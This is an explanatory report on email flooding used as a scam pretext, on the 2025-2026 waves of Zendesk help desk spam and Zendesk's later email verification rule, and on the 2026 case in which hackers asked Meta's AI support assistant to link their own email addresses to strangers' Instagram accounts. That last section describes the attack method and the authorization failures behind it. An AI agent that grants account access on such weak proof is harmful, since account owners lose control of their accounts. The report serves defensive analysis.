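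Early filters caught genuine mail from customers and suppliers. Employees reported missing messages, and the response team adjusted the rules in response. In one check, the team tested its proposed rules on 1,905 legitimate messages and found that they wouldn't newly block any. Even if the sample was random, that result is statistically consistent with losing about one genuine message in 600. Guardian Digital cautioned that the result applied only to the sample and recommended keeping uncertain messages recoverable. It also noted that a quieter inbox doesn't prove that a flood has ended, because restrictions earlier in the delivery chain may be keeping the mail out.

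Other attackers want the victim to notice the flood. Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext*, published in November 2026, describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox and then, as the volume of mail peaks, contact the employee on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, while posing as IT support. *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams* (Markovic, 2026) says attackers use this recurring scheme to trick employees into granting remote access. The security company Sophos had described campaigns in January 2025 that used the same combination to help deploy ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays.

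The flood of emails makes the impostor believable because the caller offers to fix a problem the employee can see. An unexpected call from IT support might otherwise arouse suspicion. The emails don't need malicious links or attachments, so a filter that looks for these won't catch them. The employee can expose the trick by hanging up and calling the company's IT desk on a number they already have.

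Touil (2026) reports in *Subscription Bombing Feeds Fake IT Helpdesk Calls on Teams* that Fortra saw mail from Mailchimp, Mandrill, Amazon SES and SendGrid most often in these floods. All four send email on behalf of other businesses, so their prominence may reflect how much mail they carry rather than how easy their customers' forms are to abuse. A company under attack can hardly block them, because genuine suppliers may use them too. The services are better placed to help, since each can see when many of its customers suddenly email the same person.

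Such mail can come from customer service systems as well as from newsletters and new accounts. When a flood of emails hit staff and students in March 2025, the University of St Andrews' *Mail bombing attack* (2025) warned that the messages often looked like subscription confirmations, customer service replies or responses from ticketing systems.

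## The help desk email floods of 2025 and 2026

The inbox floods of 2016 came mainly from newsletters and new website accounts. In October 2025 attackers used company help desks instead, and two larger waves followed in January and February 2026. Zendesk supplied the help desk software in all three waves.

### October 2025

In mid-October 2025, Brian Krebs received thousands of emails in a few hours, each confirming a support request he had never made. They came from hundreds of companies, including Capcom, CompTIA, Discord, GMAC, NordVPN, Tinder and The Washington Post, which alone sent him dozens that week. Some subject lines warned of a supposed police investigation involving his website, and others insulted him, KrebsOnSecurity reported on 17 October. The emails carried the companies' own domain names rather than Zendesk's, and a reply to one of The Washington Post's notices would have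 gone to the newspaper's real help address.

The much smaller flood in *Support Ticket #1* came in the same month. On 3 October, Discord had disclosed a breach that exposed users' email addresses, and the website owner first assumed his had leaked. The stranger who wrote the subject lines was using that news. Of the 14 companies that repeated the stranger's subject line, 13 sent the owner one that mentioned Discord, and the game EVE Online sent a "safety alert" about the breach, supposedly from the police in Madagascar. Someone who had just read about the breach might well have believed one of these.

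He complained to Zendesk on 14 October. Three days later Zendesk published an announcement about the problem, and soon afterwards he stopped receiving the emails. He couldn't tell whether Zendesk had fixed something or had asked its customers to close their forms for a while.

### January and February 2026

The second wave began on 18 January and reached people around the world. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* lists senders including Discord, Tinder, Riot Games, Dropbox, CD Projekt, NordVPN and the Tennessee departments of labor and revenue. Some people received hundreds of emails in a very short time. By 23 January, Malwarebytes had seen complaints of more than 1,000 emails.

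The subject lines were odder than in October. Some offered free Discord Nitro, the chat service's paid subscription, and one imitated a sign-in alert from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Many paired a government with a video game company, such as "LEGAL NOTICE FROM ISRAEL FOR koei Tecmo". CPO Magazine's *Hackers Abuse Convenience Feature of Zendesk Support Systems for Strange Spam Campaign* suggests that a program may have assembled the subject lines from lists of places, game companies and legal terms. It reports no clear pattern in who received the emails. Dropbox and the games publisher 2K told people to ignore them.

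Zendesk said it had added monitoring and limits to detect unusual activity and stop it sooner. The email industry trade site emailexpert (2026) reported that the wave was still under way on 23 January. It also relayed reports that attackers were flooding particular people's inboxes with thousands of automatic replies.

A third wave came in early February, about two weeks after the second had started. SC Media's *2nd spam wave exploits unsecured Zendesk systems* describes people receiving hundreds of emails in quick succession, often with the subject "Activate your account". On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one person counted 201 activation emails in 98 minutes. Another received more than 15 in ten minutes, from companies including Dropbox, SoundCloud and GitLab. A third person had received hundreds of emails in January and now had thousands.

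These emails no longer contained threats or fake legal orders. The person who had received thousands of emails thought Zendesk had started requiring people to activate an account before their ticket opened, so the attacker's requests now triggered activation emails. This guess fits Zendesk's documentation, which describes a welcome email that asks newly registered users to verify their address and choose a password. If the guess is right, the change stopped the attacker from controlling the words but did not limit the number of emails, a weakness that confirmed opt-in also had in 2016.

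### How an open help desk answers a stranger

Zendesk lets operators set up a help desk as open, closed or restricted. Anyone can submit a request to an open help desk. A closed one accepts requests only from people the operator has already added, and a restricted one accepts them only from email addresses at domains the operator has approved. In its guide, Zendesk suggests the open type for companies that sell products and support the general public, and describes the closed type as typical of in-house IT desks.

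Operators of an open help desk could still require users to register, in which case Zendesk held each request until the user had verified their address. But registration was optional by default, according to Zendesk's guide to these settings. If registration was not required, a request became a ticket immediately. Zendesk also created a user record for the address on the form, marked it as unverified, and still sent email to that address.

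A rule called a trigger sends the confirmation. Zendesk provides a standard set of triggers, which it describes as best practices for a typical help desk. One of them emails the address on the ticket as soon as a request arrives. Operators can edit or deactivate triggers, but Zendesk warns against deactivating all of them because customers would then hear nothing about their requests.

The wording comes from a template with placeholders, which the software replaces with details from the ticket. A template might greet the customer by name and repeat the request's title in the subject line so that a genuine customer can see what the email is about. In an open help desk, though, the name and title are whatever the requester typed. In an example from Zendesk's advice on spam, a greeting that should read "Dear Amanda Smith" comes out as "Dear www.spam.com". Zendesk tells operators of open help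 desks to use fixed text in the first reply.

Zendesk had already dealt with part of this problem. If a help desk is open and doesn't require registration, the software generally blanks out any placeholder that would copy the text of the request into the first confirmation. Zendesk lists 15 such placeholders and says the rule keeps spammers from using an operator's account to spread their messages. Operators can't override it. The list doesn't include the title or the requester's name, so a stranger could no longer send a full message under a company's name but could still send a title, which is long enough for a false police demand.

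### Why the rate limits failed

The February figures help explain why Zendesk's rate limits failed against a "distributed, many-against-one" flood. People on Hacker News reported getting one or two emails from each help desk. At that rate, the 201 emails that one of them received in 98 minutes came from roughly 100 to 200 help desks, each of which had handled only one or two requests from that address. A real customer who accidentally submits a form twice looks the same, so no reasonable limit at a single company would have stopped the flood.

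Zendesk could notice the floods more easily than its customers could, because it ran the software for all of them and could in principle count how many confirmations were going to one address. Krebs didn't report what Zendesk's limits counted, but the dozens of emails from The Washington Post suggest that the limits didn't tightly restrict how often even one company could email the same person. The limits added in January may have been better, but they didn't prevent the February wave. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users across the world* concluded that the new safety features didn't appear to be working.

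Zendesk also used a CAPTCHA to check for bots. It is on by default and operators can't turn it off, but visitors see a puzzle only if the software flags them as suspicious. Zendesk expected the CAPTCHA to stop many attempts at abuse. It evidently let a great many requests through in these three waves, and Zendesk doesn't explain why in its advisories.

### What the attacker gains

A help desk usually sends one automatic reply per request, and support staff sometimes follow up personally, so its amplification factor is only slightly above one. An attacker who wants to send someone 1,000 emails therefore has to submit nearly as many requests. Each request also adds a ticket to the company's queue and takes up staff time. Malwarebytes noted complaints about flooded queues as well as flooded inboxes.

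The attacker could have sent the victim 1,000 emails directly, using no more messages than it took to go through help desks, but this would probably have achieved much less. Mail providers quickly distrust an unknown server that suddenly sends one person 1,000 emails, and the victim can block it with a single rule. Confirmations from many real help desks avoid both problems. One Hacker News user wrote a filter that blocked everything sent through Zendesk, but warned that it was "very aggressive" and that people would have to turn it off whenever they were expecting a genuine support email.

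The attacker is also hidden, as in a reflected network attack. The companies or Zendesk would have any record of who filled in the forms, so Krebs would have needed their help to trace the person who flooded his inbox.

The good sender reputation that helps these emails get past spam filters seems to wear out. In January, most reports described the emails landing in people's inboxes. By February, one Hacker News user found that nearly all of the 50 or so he had received were marked as spam. Another said Gmail had caught every email from an address on Zendesk's own domain and most of those from companies' domains. These reports cover only a few people's inboxes, but the pattern is plausible. emailexpert warns that two days of such spam can damage a support address's reputation for weeks or months. It gives no measurements, and the damage probably varies a lot between companies.

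### The dispute over responsibility

Zendesk denied that its product had a vulnerability and defended open forms as a long-standing option that many operators used to simplify support. Its spokesperson Carolyn Camoens told Krebs that Zendesk recommended accepting requests only from verified users, but that some customers preferred an anonymous set-up "due to various business reasons".

The website owner dates Zendesk's first announcement to 17 October, while Malwarebytes and others refer to a December advisory. The dates may differ because Zendesk later put a longer notice above the original text. The first announcement gave operators two pieces of advice. The first was to remove certain placeholders from the first reply, which is easy to do but removes only the stranger's words.

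The second was to accept tickets only from users the operator had added, which means running a closed help desk. That would have stopped the abuse, but it makes little sense for a company like Tinder or Dropbox, which can't know in advance who will need help. In its guide, Zendesk had steered companies that serve the public towards an open help desk. An operator could have followed that guide, kept the standard confirmation email and left registration optional, and ended up with a help desk that would email any address a stranger entered.

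Some security specialists still put most of the blame on operators. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that the remedy was "a configuration change", not a patch, and that companies should have asked from the start whether their support system could become a spam relay. He thought most had no need to accept tickets from unverified addresses. A Hacker News commenter, discussing Zendesk's checks on incoming mail, likewise complained that administrators kept disabling protections for fear of missing a customer's message.

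That fear is sometimes justified. In Zendesk Community's *Verification for anonymous help center requests* (2026), an email provider explained that its customers often write in because they can't get into their email. If they had to click a link in an email before getting help, the customers who need help most couldn't get it.

Damon Small, a board member at the security firm Xcape, disagreed in CPO Magazine. He argued that preventing abuse should be a basic security requirement for shared platforms and "not merely an optional setting", and he criticised Zendesk's response for leaving so much to its customers. emailexpert wrote that thousands of operators won't change their settings until somebody notices that the company's reputation is suffering.

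Zendesk had also known about the problem for more than two and a half years when Krebs's inbox filled up. In *Feature request*, posted on Zendesk's customer forum on 13 March 2023, Piotr (2023) reported that an attacker could send any number of emails to any recipient with a title of the attacker's choosing. Zendesk's support team had told him that the only way to prevent this, for the time being, was to remove the ticket title from every automatic email about new tickets. He was reluctant because the title was a "standard placeholder", and he asked Zendesk to change the software instead. Kirsten Wilson, a Zendesk product manager, apologised for the attack, repeated the advice and asked why he would prefer a different solution.

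This history makes Zendesk's position hard to accept in full. No one broke into anything, and every operator could have changed its settings. But Zendesk understood the risk well enough to blank out the text of requests for everyone, while letting each operator decide whether to do the same for the title. It also left an authentication requirement that it called "highly effective at preventing spam" off by default, because it made anonymous requests harder. Many companies never revisit a default, and this one mostly hurt people who weren't their customers and couldn't change it.

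Zendesk seems to have changed its view after the February wave. On 26 February, Zendesk (2026) announced that it would start verifying the addresses on anonymous requests by default, and acknowledged that this was more reliable than rate limits.

### Who did it, and why

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the floods, and their motive is unknown. Malwarebytes, which raised the question in a headline, answered "we have no idea."

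The flood that hit Krebs looks like harassment, because he reports on cybercriminals, attackers had flooded him before, and some of the subject lines were personal insults. The January wave is harder to explain, because it hit many people with no obvious connection to each other and the emails contained no malicious links, scam phone numbers or requests for money. The false legal demands in both waves suggest the same attacker, but anyone could have copied the idea after Krebs published his article.

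There are several theories about the attackers' motive. They may simply have enjoyed the disruption, or had a grudge against Zendesk. The website owner wondered whether someone wanted to damage Discord, since its name came up so often. The attackers may also have been testing how well such emails get past spam filters before trying something worse, although CPO Magazine pointed out that it would be unwise to alert Zendesk first. It also mentioned a theory that they were checking which addresses on a long list were in use. This seems unlikely to have worked well, since the confirmations went to the outsiders and the attackers couldn't open the tickets. TechRadar reported speculation that the real target was Zendesk, whose servers would have less capacity for genuine emails while sending bogus ones, but it cited no evidence that genuine emails were delayed.

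Some people on Hacker News suspected that the emails were meant to hide alerts about a break-in, as other email floods have done, but none of them described finding a break-in. This would also be an odd explanation for the January wave as a whole, because a thief needs to distract only the person they are robbing.

CPO Magazine names one group with a record of similar activity, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, but found no concrete sign that it was involved. The group has targeted help desk staff through Zendesk, registered dozens of web addresses that resemble Zendesk's, and flooded security staff with email to hide real warnings. It usually tries to get into a company's systems through that company's employees, whereas these floods mostly reached members of the public.

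## Zendesk's email verification rule and what it cost

On 26 February, about three weeks after the third wave of floods, Zendesk (2026) announced that it would verify the email address on requests from people who aren't signed in. Help desks would hold each request until the owner of the address clicked a link. The rule would apply by default, starting with one group of accounts on 10 March. Many operators objected, and on 19 March Zendesk gave them a way to turn it off.

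### From the form to the ticket

Before the change, if a player who had lost access to a game account filled in the publisher's support form, a help desk that didn't require registration would immediately create a ticket and email a confirmation to the address on the form. Now it creates a suspended ticket, which sits in a queue separate from the list that staff work from. The player sees a message on the web page saying that the request hasn't been submitted yet.

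The software then sends an email to the address on the form. The subject line is "Please verify your email address", and the default text asks the recipient to follow a link to confirm that the address is theirs. This text includes nothing the requester typed. The email comes from the publisher's support address, and the link works only once.

When the player clicks the link, the suspended ticket becomes an ordinary one, with every field and attachment intact. The triggers run only after that, and send the usual confirmation. Staff can also recover the ticket by hand, which helps customers who can't read their email. If neither happens, Zendesk permanently deletes the ticket after 14 days. Unlike the registration option Zendesk already offered, the rule doesn't require the player to create an account.

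If a stranger typed in the player's address, the player can ignore the verification email and should hear nothing more. A ticket with a false police demand in its title stays in the queue. This protection partly depends on staff, because recovering a ticket by hand sends the usual confirmation even though the owner of the address never agreed to it. Staff need some reason to think a request is genuine before recovering it, especially when recovering many at once.

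Genuine customers also lost the instant answers that some operators provided to web forms. These operators had an AI support agent, or an older tool that recommends articles, respond from the company's help pages. According to the announcement, these replies no longer show for anonymous requests. A Zendesk employee told customers on Zendesk Community that auto-replies and article recommendations would still arrive after the person clicked the verification link. Both statements can be true if the announcement refers to answers that used to appear as soon as someone sent the form.

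The rule covers anonymous requests made through the web form, the support tool that companies build into mobile apps, the contact form in Zendesk's older website widget, and one of Zendesk's programming interfaces. The exclusions Zendesk lists include requests from signed-in users, tickets that staff create, phone calls, messaging, and emails to a support address. The employee said that direct emails already go through industry-standard checks, and that web forms had become the main entry point for these attacks.

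### What customers objected to

The thread on Zendesk's forum began on 3 March with a request for a way to turn the rule off and grew to 79 replies. Several companies wrote that all their requests were anonymous. One with a very small support team and more than 700,000 users said it had no way to warn its users.

Many customers complained about the short notice. On 4 March, a global brand wrote on Zendesk Community that it had fewer than three working days to adapt, and others said they couldn't test the process before it went live. Two days later, a Zendesk product manager conceded that the change was abrupt and that the company hadn't given customers enough information or time. Zendesk extended the rollout to mid-April and let operators apply for a delay until 7 May.

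Every anonymous request triggers a new verification email, even if the help desk has already verified the address. A financial firm expected its customers to ask, "I just verified yesterday, why again?" Another company wanted an exemption for people who had written before.

Zendesk confirmed that it would verify each request separately, but didn't explain why in its announcement. One good reason is that an earlier click shows only that the owner of an address once approved a request, not who has typed in the address today. Exempting verified addresses would have removed the protection from a company's existing customers. Recognising the browser in which someone had verified an address might have spared regular customers some of the repeated checks without this drawback.

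Requests with legal consequences were a harder problem. One company received about 65% of its tickets through web forms, including requests to delete personal data, and feared losing them in "Suspended ticket purgatory". It found the suspended queue hard to search and couldn't use triggers to pick out urgent cases, because triggers don't run on suspended tickets. Another comment warned of "legal and monetary culpability" if staff missed certain contacts.

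The 14-day limit adds to the pressure on staff. If 10,000 genuine customers fill in a company's form each month and 5% of them miss the verification email, staff have to find 500 genuine requests a month among the spam, each within two weeks. Customers whose requests aren't found in time have to notice that no one has replied and write again.

Some operators warned customers so that they would miss fewer verification emails. *Email Verification is Required for Anonymous Web Requests*, from the technology distributor TD SYNNEX, explained the new process that would start on 24 March. *Verification for Help Center Requests*, from the online tabletop gaming site Roll20, advised anyone who hadn't heard from support to check whether the verification email had been blocked or sent to spam. Such notices help most if customers see them before filling in the form.

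Zendesk (2026) promised better tools for the queue, and on 7 May it began adding filters for the reason a ticket was suspended, the sender's address and the subject. One customer had asked for them before the rule took effect, because its staff would otherwise be unable to find genuine requests. Most operators were due to receive the rule by the end of March, more than five weeks before the first filters.

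Outside developers moved faster to help companies deal with suspended tickets. Zendesk's *Release notes through 2026 04 03* (2026) list a new app called Spam Recovery Pro, which lets staff recover suspended tickets in bulk and gets around a limit of 100 tickets in Zendesk's own interface. In October, according to Releasebot's *Zendesk Release Notes*, a paid app called Syft offered to sort suspended tickets by rules. The apps don't show how many genuine requests got stuck, but their developers evidently expected companies to spend enough time on the queue to want help with it.

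One company's mobile app produced 50 to 100 anonymous tickets a day without collecting an email address, so there was nowhere to send a verification link. The announcement exempts requests like these, which makes sense because without an address there is no outsider to protect.

Companies that had connected other software to their help desks had more trouble. One said that all its integrations would have stopped working if its team hadn't rushed to change them. The financial firm relied on automation to resolve requests on weekends and holidays, when it had no staff on duty, and expected those requests to get stuck. Zendesk had assured customers that auto-replies would still work and that "the timing has simply shifted". The firm objected that an auto-reply that waits for a click is no longer immediate.

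The firm also told customers to upload sensitive documents, such as proof of funds, through the web form instead of sending them in unencrypted emails. If verification made the form too annoying, some customers might go back to email, which would be less private.

Several companies worried about the verification link. They work hard to teach people not to click suspicious links in emails, and their help desks would now send emails with a link that customers had to click. During the floods, Zendesk had itself told outsiders that it was best not to click any links in suspicious emails. A genuine customer has just seen a notice on the form, so the email shouldn't be a complete surprise, but the subject line is vague and operators can't tailor the message to each of their brands. One Zendesk customer expected many people to mistake it for phishing or ignore it.

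Another customer suggested emailing a one-time code instead of a link. The requester would type the code into the page where they had filled in the form, and an outsider who opened the email would have no link to click by mistake. This seems safer for outsiders and avoids teaching customers a bad habit. Zendesk kept the link for web forms, but by December it had introduced one-time codes for opening email attachments and for identifying people who chat with an AI support agent.

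The financial firm also argued that it should be exempt because its automatic replies didn't repeat anything the requester had typed, and so posed no risk of spreading spam. It was true that a stranger couldn't use these replies to deliver a false police demand, but they could still add to a flood of emails, as the activation emails had in February.

A stronger argument for the firm would have been that the new rule hardly helped an outsider whose address a stranger had typed in. The firm's help desk already sent one fixed email for every request, and it would still do so under the rule. The main gain was that the false request wouldn't reach the firm's active queue, where staff might have written to the outsider personally, but every genuine customer had to click a link.

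The case for an exemption was even stronger where strangers couldn't reach the form. One company used a separate help desk for staff matters such as leave and pay, and said it received no spam. Another let people into its help center only after they logged in to its product. *Why will Anonymous Requester Verification be mandatory?* (2026), a separate complaint on the forum, cited forms inside other systems that had already identified the user. Zendesk's software treated all these people as anonymous because they hadn't signed in to Zendesk itself.

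### How the rule became optional

On 6 March, the product manager wrote that Zendesk did not plan to offer a permanent way to turn verification off. He or she called verification "the surest way to stop mail relay attacks" and said it would also protect Zendesk's ability to deliver email. If mail providers start to distrust Zendesk's servers, any Zendesk customer's replies may go to spam folders, even if its own help desk has never sent spam.

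Many customers thought the choice should be theirs. On 4 March, one wrote that organisations could decide for themselves "what risks they are willing to accept". This is reasonable for risks to a company's own queue or reputation, but outsiders harmed by a flood never accepted the risk. The argument is much stronger for a staff-only help desk, where there are few outsiders to harm.

Complaints continued, and on 11 March Zendesk closed the separate discussion and directed people to the main thread, citing the high volume of concern. Some customers said they were considering other suppliers, and one had a contract up for renewal in April.

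On 19 March, Zendesk added a checkbox that let operators turn verification off. Only the first group of accounts had received the rule by then, so most operators could opt out before it took effect. Zendesk warned next to the instructions that turning verification off could let spammers use the account, and that Zendesk might turn it back on if it detected an attack.

A customer asked what would count as an attack. The product manager answered on Zendesk Community that Zendesk generally looked for a large flood of anonymous messages within one help desk, with different email addresses given as the requesters. Zendesk had set no numerical threshold. Its abuse team would decide manually when to step in and would inform the customer.

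This describes one help desk emailing many people, whereas in the flood that hit Krebs, hundreds of help desks emailed one person. The answer doesn't mention counting the emails that all of Zendesk's customers together send to one address, though Zendesk said it had other protections and that more were coming.

The product manager also wrote that verification was "not our preferred method for stopping spam" and that Zendesk was optimistic about stopping the attacks without it. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had called verification the surest method and refused to make it optional. Zendesk still strongly recommended it, and its announcement still describes it as more reliable than rate limits. Pressure from customers probably explains more of the change than new evidence about the attacks, since Zendesk cited no such evidence.

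The checkbox probably weakened the rule less than it might seem. Outsiders are now protected unless an operator turns verification off, whereas before March an operator had to act to protect them, so far more help desks should be protected than before. From April, a company could also check its audit log, a record of changes to its account, to see whether someone had altered the setting, according to Zendesk's *Release notes through 2026 04 24* (2026). Zendesk has not said how many operators turned verification off.

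### A minimum standard for incoming email

In March, Zendesk told customers that it had left email out of the rule because there were already checks on senders. At that time, however, operators could turn off Zendesk's sender authentication setting. On 18 June, Zendesk (2026) announced that all accounts would have to meet a minimum standard.

The setting makes the help desk check incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which can catch a forged "From" address before the help desk replies. Emailing a company from a forged address has much the same effect as typing a stranger's address into a form, because the company's reply goes to the stranger.

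Zendesk immediately stopped accounts that already used the checks from turning them off, and turned the checks on for all new accounts. It set 23 September as the start of the rollout to existing accounts that had them turned off. The standard level, "Minimal", suspends only clear attempts at forgery, so as not to disrupt genuine mail. Operators can choose a stricter level.

Zendesk said it made the change to secure accounts by default and to stop its spam filter from suspending genuine emails that a company had forwarded to its help desk. Forwarding can make a genuine email look forged because the message arrives from a server that the original sender's domain doesn't list. Zendesk said that making the checks universal would help it handle these cases, and that it would adjust its spam thresholds for mail that passes.

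Zendesk removed the option to turn off sender authentication for email three months after it had added an option to turn off address verification for web forms. This may be because address verification requires every genuine customer to take an extra step, which some won't do, while mail servers authenticate senders without involving the customer, who usually never learns that it happened.

### The email that still arrives

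Verification keeps a stranger's words from reaching the outsider and prevents the automatic replies that used to follow. It also keeps false requests out of the active queue, so staff are less likely to mistake the outsider for a customer and write to them. But each anonymous request still sends one email to the address on the form. Under the new rule, the person who counted 201 activation emails in 98 minutes could have received 201 verification emails instead. Confirmed opt-in had left the same gap in 2016, and QUIC limits how much a server may send to an unproven address for a similar reason.

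The new verification emails are easier for recipients to filter than those in the earlier floods, whose subject lines varied with whatever the attacker typed. The default verification email always has the same subject, so a single filter rule could move most of them out of the inbox, though it would miss translated or customised versions. Recipients would also have to remember the rule the next time they asked a company for help, but filtering is much less drastic than blocking everything Zendesk sends.

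Limiting the number of emails would help more. If Zendesk sent at most ten verification emails a day to any one address, counted across all its customers, the person who received 201 emails would have received ten. The help desk could keep requests beyond the limit in the suspended queue without sending an email, so staff could still find genuine ones from the few people who ask more than ten companies for help in a day.

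Zendesk has used limits of this general kind for other emails. In March, an employee told customers that the company had limited the rate of welcome emails to new accounts without announcing the change publicly. On 31 March, Zendesk (2026) also began strengthening protection on its registration and password reset pages, where a visitor sees a checkbox only if the software needs further confirmation. In its announcement of the verification rule, Zendesk says that rate limits help in general but describes no cap on the verification emails themselves.

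There is no published measure of how well the rule works. The product manager said on 6 March that Zendesk was "instrumenting the impact", which suggests that it collects the relevant data, and Zendesk said in its announcement that verification "materially reduces" the opportunity for abuse. Zendesk also introduced rate limits and other checks at around the same time, so without figures it is hard to tell how much of any decline in spam is due to verification.

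Zendesk could settle much of this by publishing how many verification emails it sends, what share of recipients click, and how many suspended tickets staff recover. Even then, a low click rate could mean either that the rule blocked a lot of spam or that many genuine customers gave up. To tell these apart, Zendesk would have to examine a sample of the unconfirmed tickets before deleting them.

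## Meta's support assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

A person can open a Zendesk support ticket by proving only that they can read email sent to an address. In the spring of 2026, an AI support agent at Meta relied on the same kind of proof to let people back into Instagram accounts, and thousands of owners lost control of their accounts.

Hackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the hacker could then reset the password and lock the owner out. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on 1 June, after hackers had shared videos of the thefts on Telegram for several days.

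### How the assistant came to reset passwords

Reports date the assistant's launch to either December 2025 or March 2026, because Meta introduced it in stages. Meta announced a test on Facebook in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (4 December 2025), then rolled the assistant out on both Facebook and Instagram on 19 March 2026. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* uses the earlier date, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* uses the later one.

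It is less clear when the assistant became able to reset Instagram passwords. In its March announcement, Meta (2026) said the assistant could take actions such as password resets "directly within Facebook and in the future, on Instagram". Meta's *Customer support* product page also lists these actions as coming soon to Instagram. But Meta also said in the announcement that it had begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with select cases in the US and Canada.

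Meta's support assistant seems to have gained the ability to send Instagram password resets through its login help. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, identifies the misused system as High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted" tool for people locked out of Instagram, who could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta hasn't said when it gave the tool this ability, but it dates the first misuse to 17 April. MacRumors cites a report by 404 Media that hackers had known of the flaw since March.

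### Whose accounts, and how many

The best-known hacked account was that of the Obama White House, unused since 2017, which carried posts mocking President Trump. Hackers also put pro-Iranian messages on the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Other reported victims included the beauty retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong and a developer who owned the username @albert. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the hackers had used the assistant, according to The Next Web.

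Many of the thieves wanted the usernames themselves, because collectors pay well for short ones. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers claimed to have taken usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give the official total as 20,225 people. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) draws on internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed more than 3,500 usernames. If all the renamed accounts were among the breached ones, as seems likely, attackers renamed about one in six of the accounts they breached.

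Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 residents covered people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who didn't have two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It called the figure an upper bound because some of these people may have been recovering their own accounts. The national total presumably uses the same definition. Meta didn't mention the other 14,000 or so accounts in the internal documents. For some of those, an attacker may have reset the password but failed to log in.

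The 20,225 accounts were stolen over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May, an average of about 450 a day, though the thefts were probably concentrated towards the end as instructions spread. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, the same day word spread across several Telegram channels.

In March, Meta had promoted an AI security system that, in early tests, prevented an account takeover by linking an unfamiliar login to a new password and profile edits. Many of the Instagram thefts must have left similar traces, but Meta took six weeks to notice and hasn't explained why. One possibility is that such a system is less likely to flag a reset that comes from the company's own support tool.

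### What Meta meant by "fixed"

On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had already fixed the issue. On Tuesday, more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed they could still steal accounts. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* named Wong and Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, among those who said they had lost usernames.

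According to Meta's letter to Nebraska, the company switched the tool off on 31 May and cancelled every unused reset link that the faulty process had produced. When it wrote the letter, Meta had not yet repaired the fault, but it promised to do so before relaunching the tool. A week later, in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, Meta told affected users that it had fixed the bug.

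Switching off the tool should have stopped new thefts by this method, and the later reports don't prove that the thefts continued. Someone could discover on Tuesday that a thief had taken their account on Sunday. Meta was also making affected users reset their passwords and pass a security check, which can look like a takeover to an owner who can't log in. People who sell stolen usernames had reasons to say that the method still worked. Wong's reports are harder to dismiss because she is a security researcher who used to work at Meta, but she couldn't see from outside how the attacker had got in. Nobody can check Meta's end date of 31 May without the company's logs.

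Isaac and Tan quote Meta's internal decision to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. This makes sense if only that tool had the fault, but Meta told attorneys general in the same period that it was still reviewing similar recovery systems.

### Proof of an address and proof of an account

The code that the assistant sent proved that whoever repeated it could read mail at the new address. Dan Moore, an identity specialist at the software company FusionAuth, points out in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* that this only confirmed the address was valid, and that the assistant "verified nothing about who was asking".

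Suppose a man asks a hotel receptionist for a spare key to room 12. She texts a code to a phone number he gives her, he reads it back, and she hands him the key. She has learned only that he can receive texts at that number. If she had texted the number the guest in room 12 left at check-in, a correct answer would have been good evidence that he was that guest.

A code sent to an address already on an Instagram account tests whether the requester controls something the owner set up earlier, but an address the requester supplies during the chat has no such connection to the owner.

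Address verification protects an outsider only when the attacker enters the outsider's address, as in the help desk floods. The Instagram thieves entered addresses they controlled, so they passed the check and the code never went to the account's owner.

Meta could not refuse every new email address, because some people need help after losing access to their old one. A graduate whose university closed her email account, for example, may have no way to read a code sent there. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks. In the blog's view, Meta wanted to automate tasks that included relinking a lost email address.

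The graduate needs another way to show that the account is hers. She might use a phone number already on the account or a device she has logged in from before. Meta had also added a selfie video to its recovery options in 2025, though its value depends on how hard it is to fake. Each of these takes longer than sending a code to a new address, and some genuine owners will fail all of them. A warning to the old address and a waiting period could reduce the harm from a wrong decision.

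### Where the check belongs

The assistant was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Meta couldn't solve this by limiting the assistant to the requester's existing permissions, because a person who is locked out has no access to the account. The assistant needed authority over accounts whose owners hadn't logged in, so the security of those accounts depended on the evidence it required before using that authority.

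*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a request can get past the last system in the chain, which recognises the agent as a legitimate caller but can't detect that it is exceeding what anyone authorised. This may have happened with Instagram's account system, since the request to send a reset link came from Meta's own support tool.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, such as one that resets passwords. Per-call authorization determines whether the agent may use a tool in a given case, with the details supplied. Checking an email address's format can't replace per-call authorization, because a thief's address is correctly formatted too.

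His demonstration closely resembles the Instagram case, although he did not study Meta's system. He built a mock shop whose agent could change the bank account that received the shop's earnings, then fed in a fixed request to switch to an attacker's account. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, carried out the change under its default settings. He then put a small separate program between the model and the tool, which compared the new account with a list approved by the shop's operator and blocked the change. He also examined the public code of LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents, and found that none of them made this check by default, although developers can add it.

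Before sending a password reset link, the account system looks up the addresses on the account and rejects any other. Ordinary code can do this, and the result doesn't depend on how the requester words the request or how sympathetic their story is.

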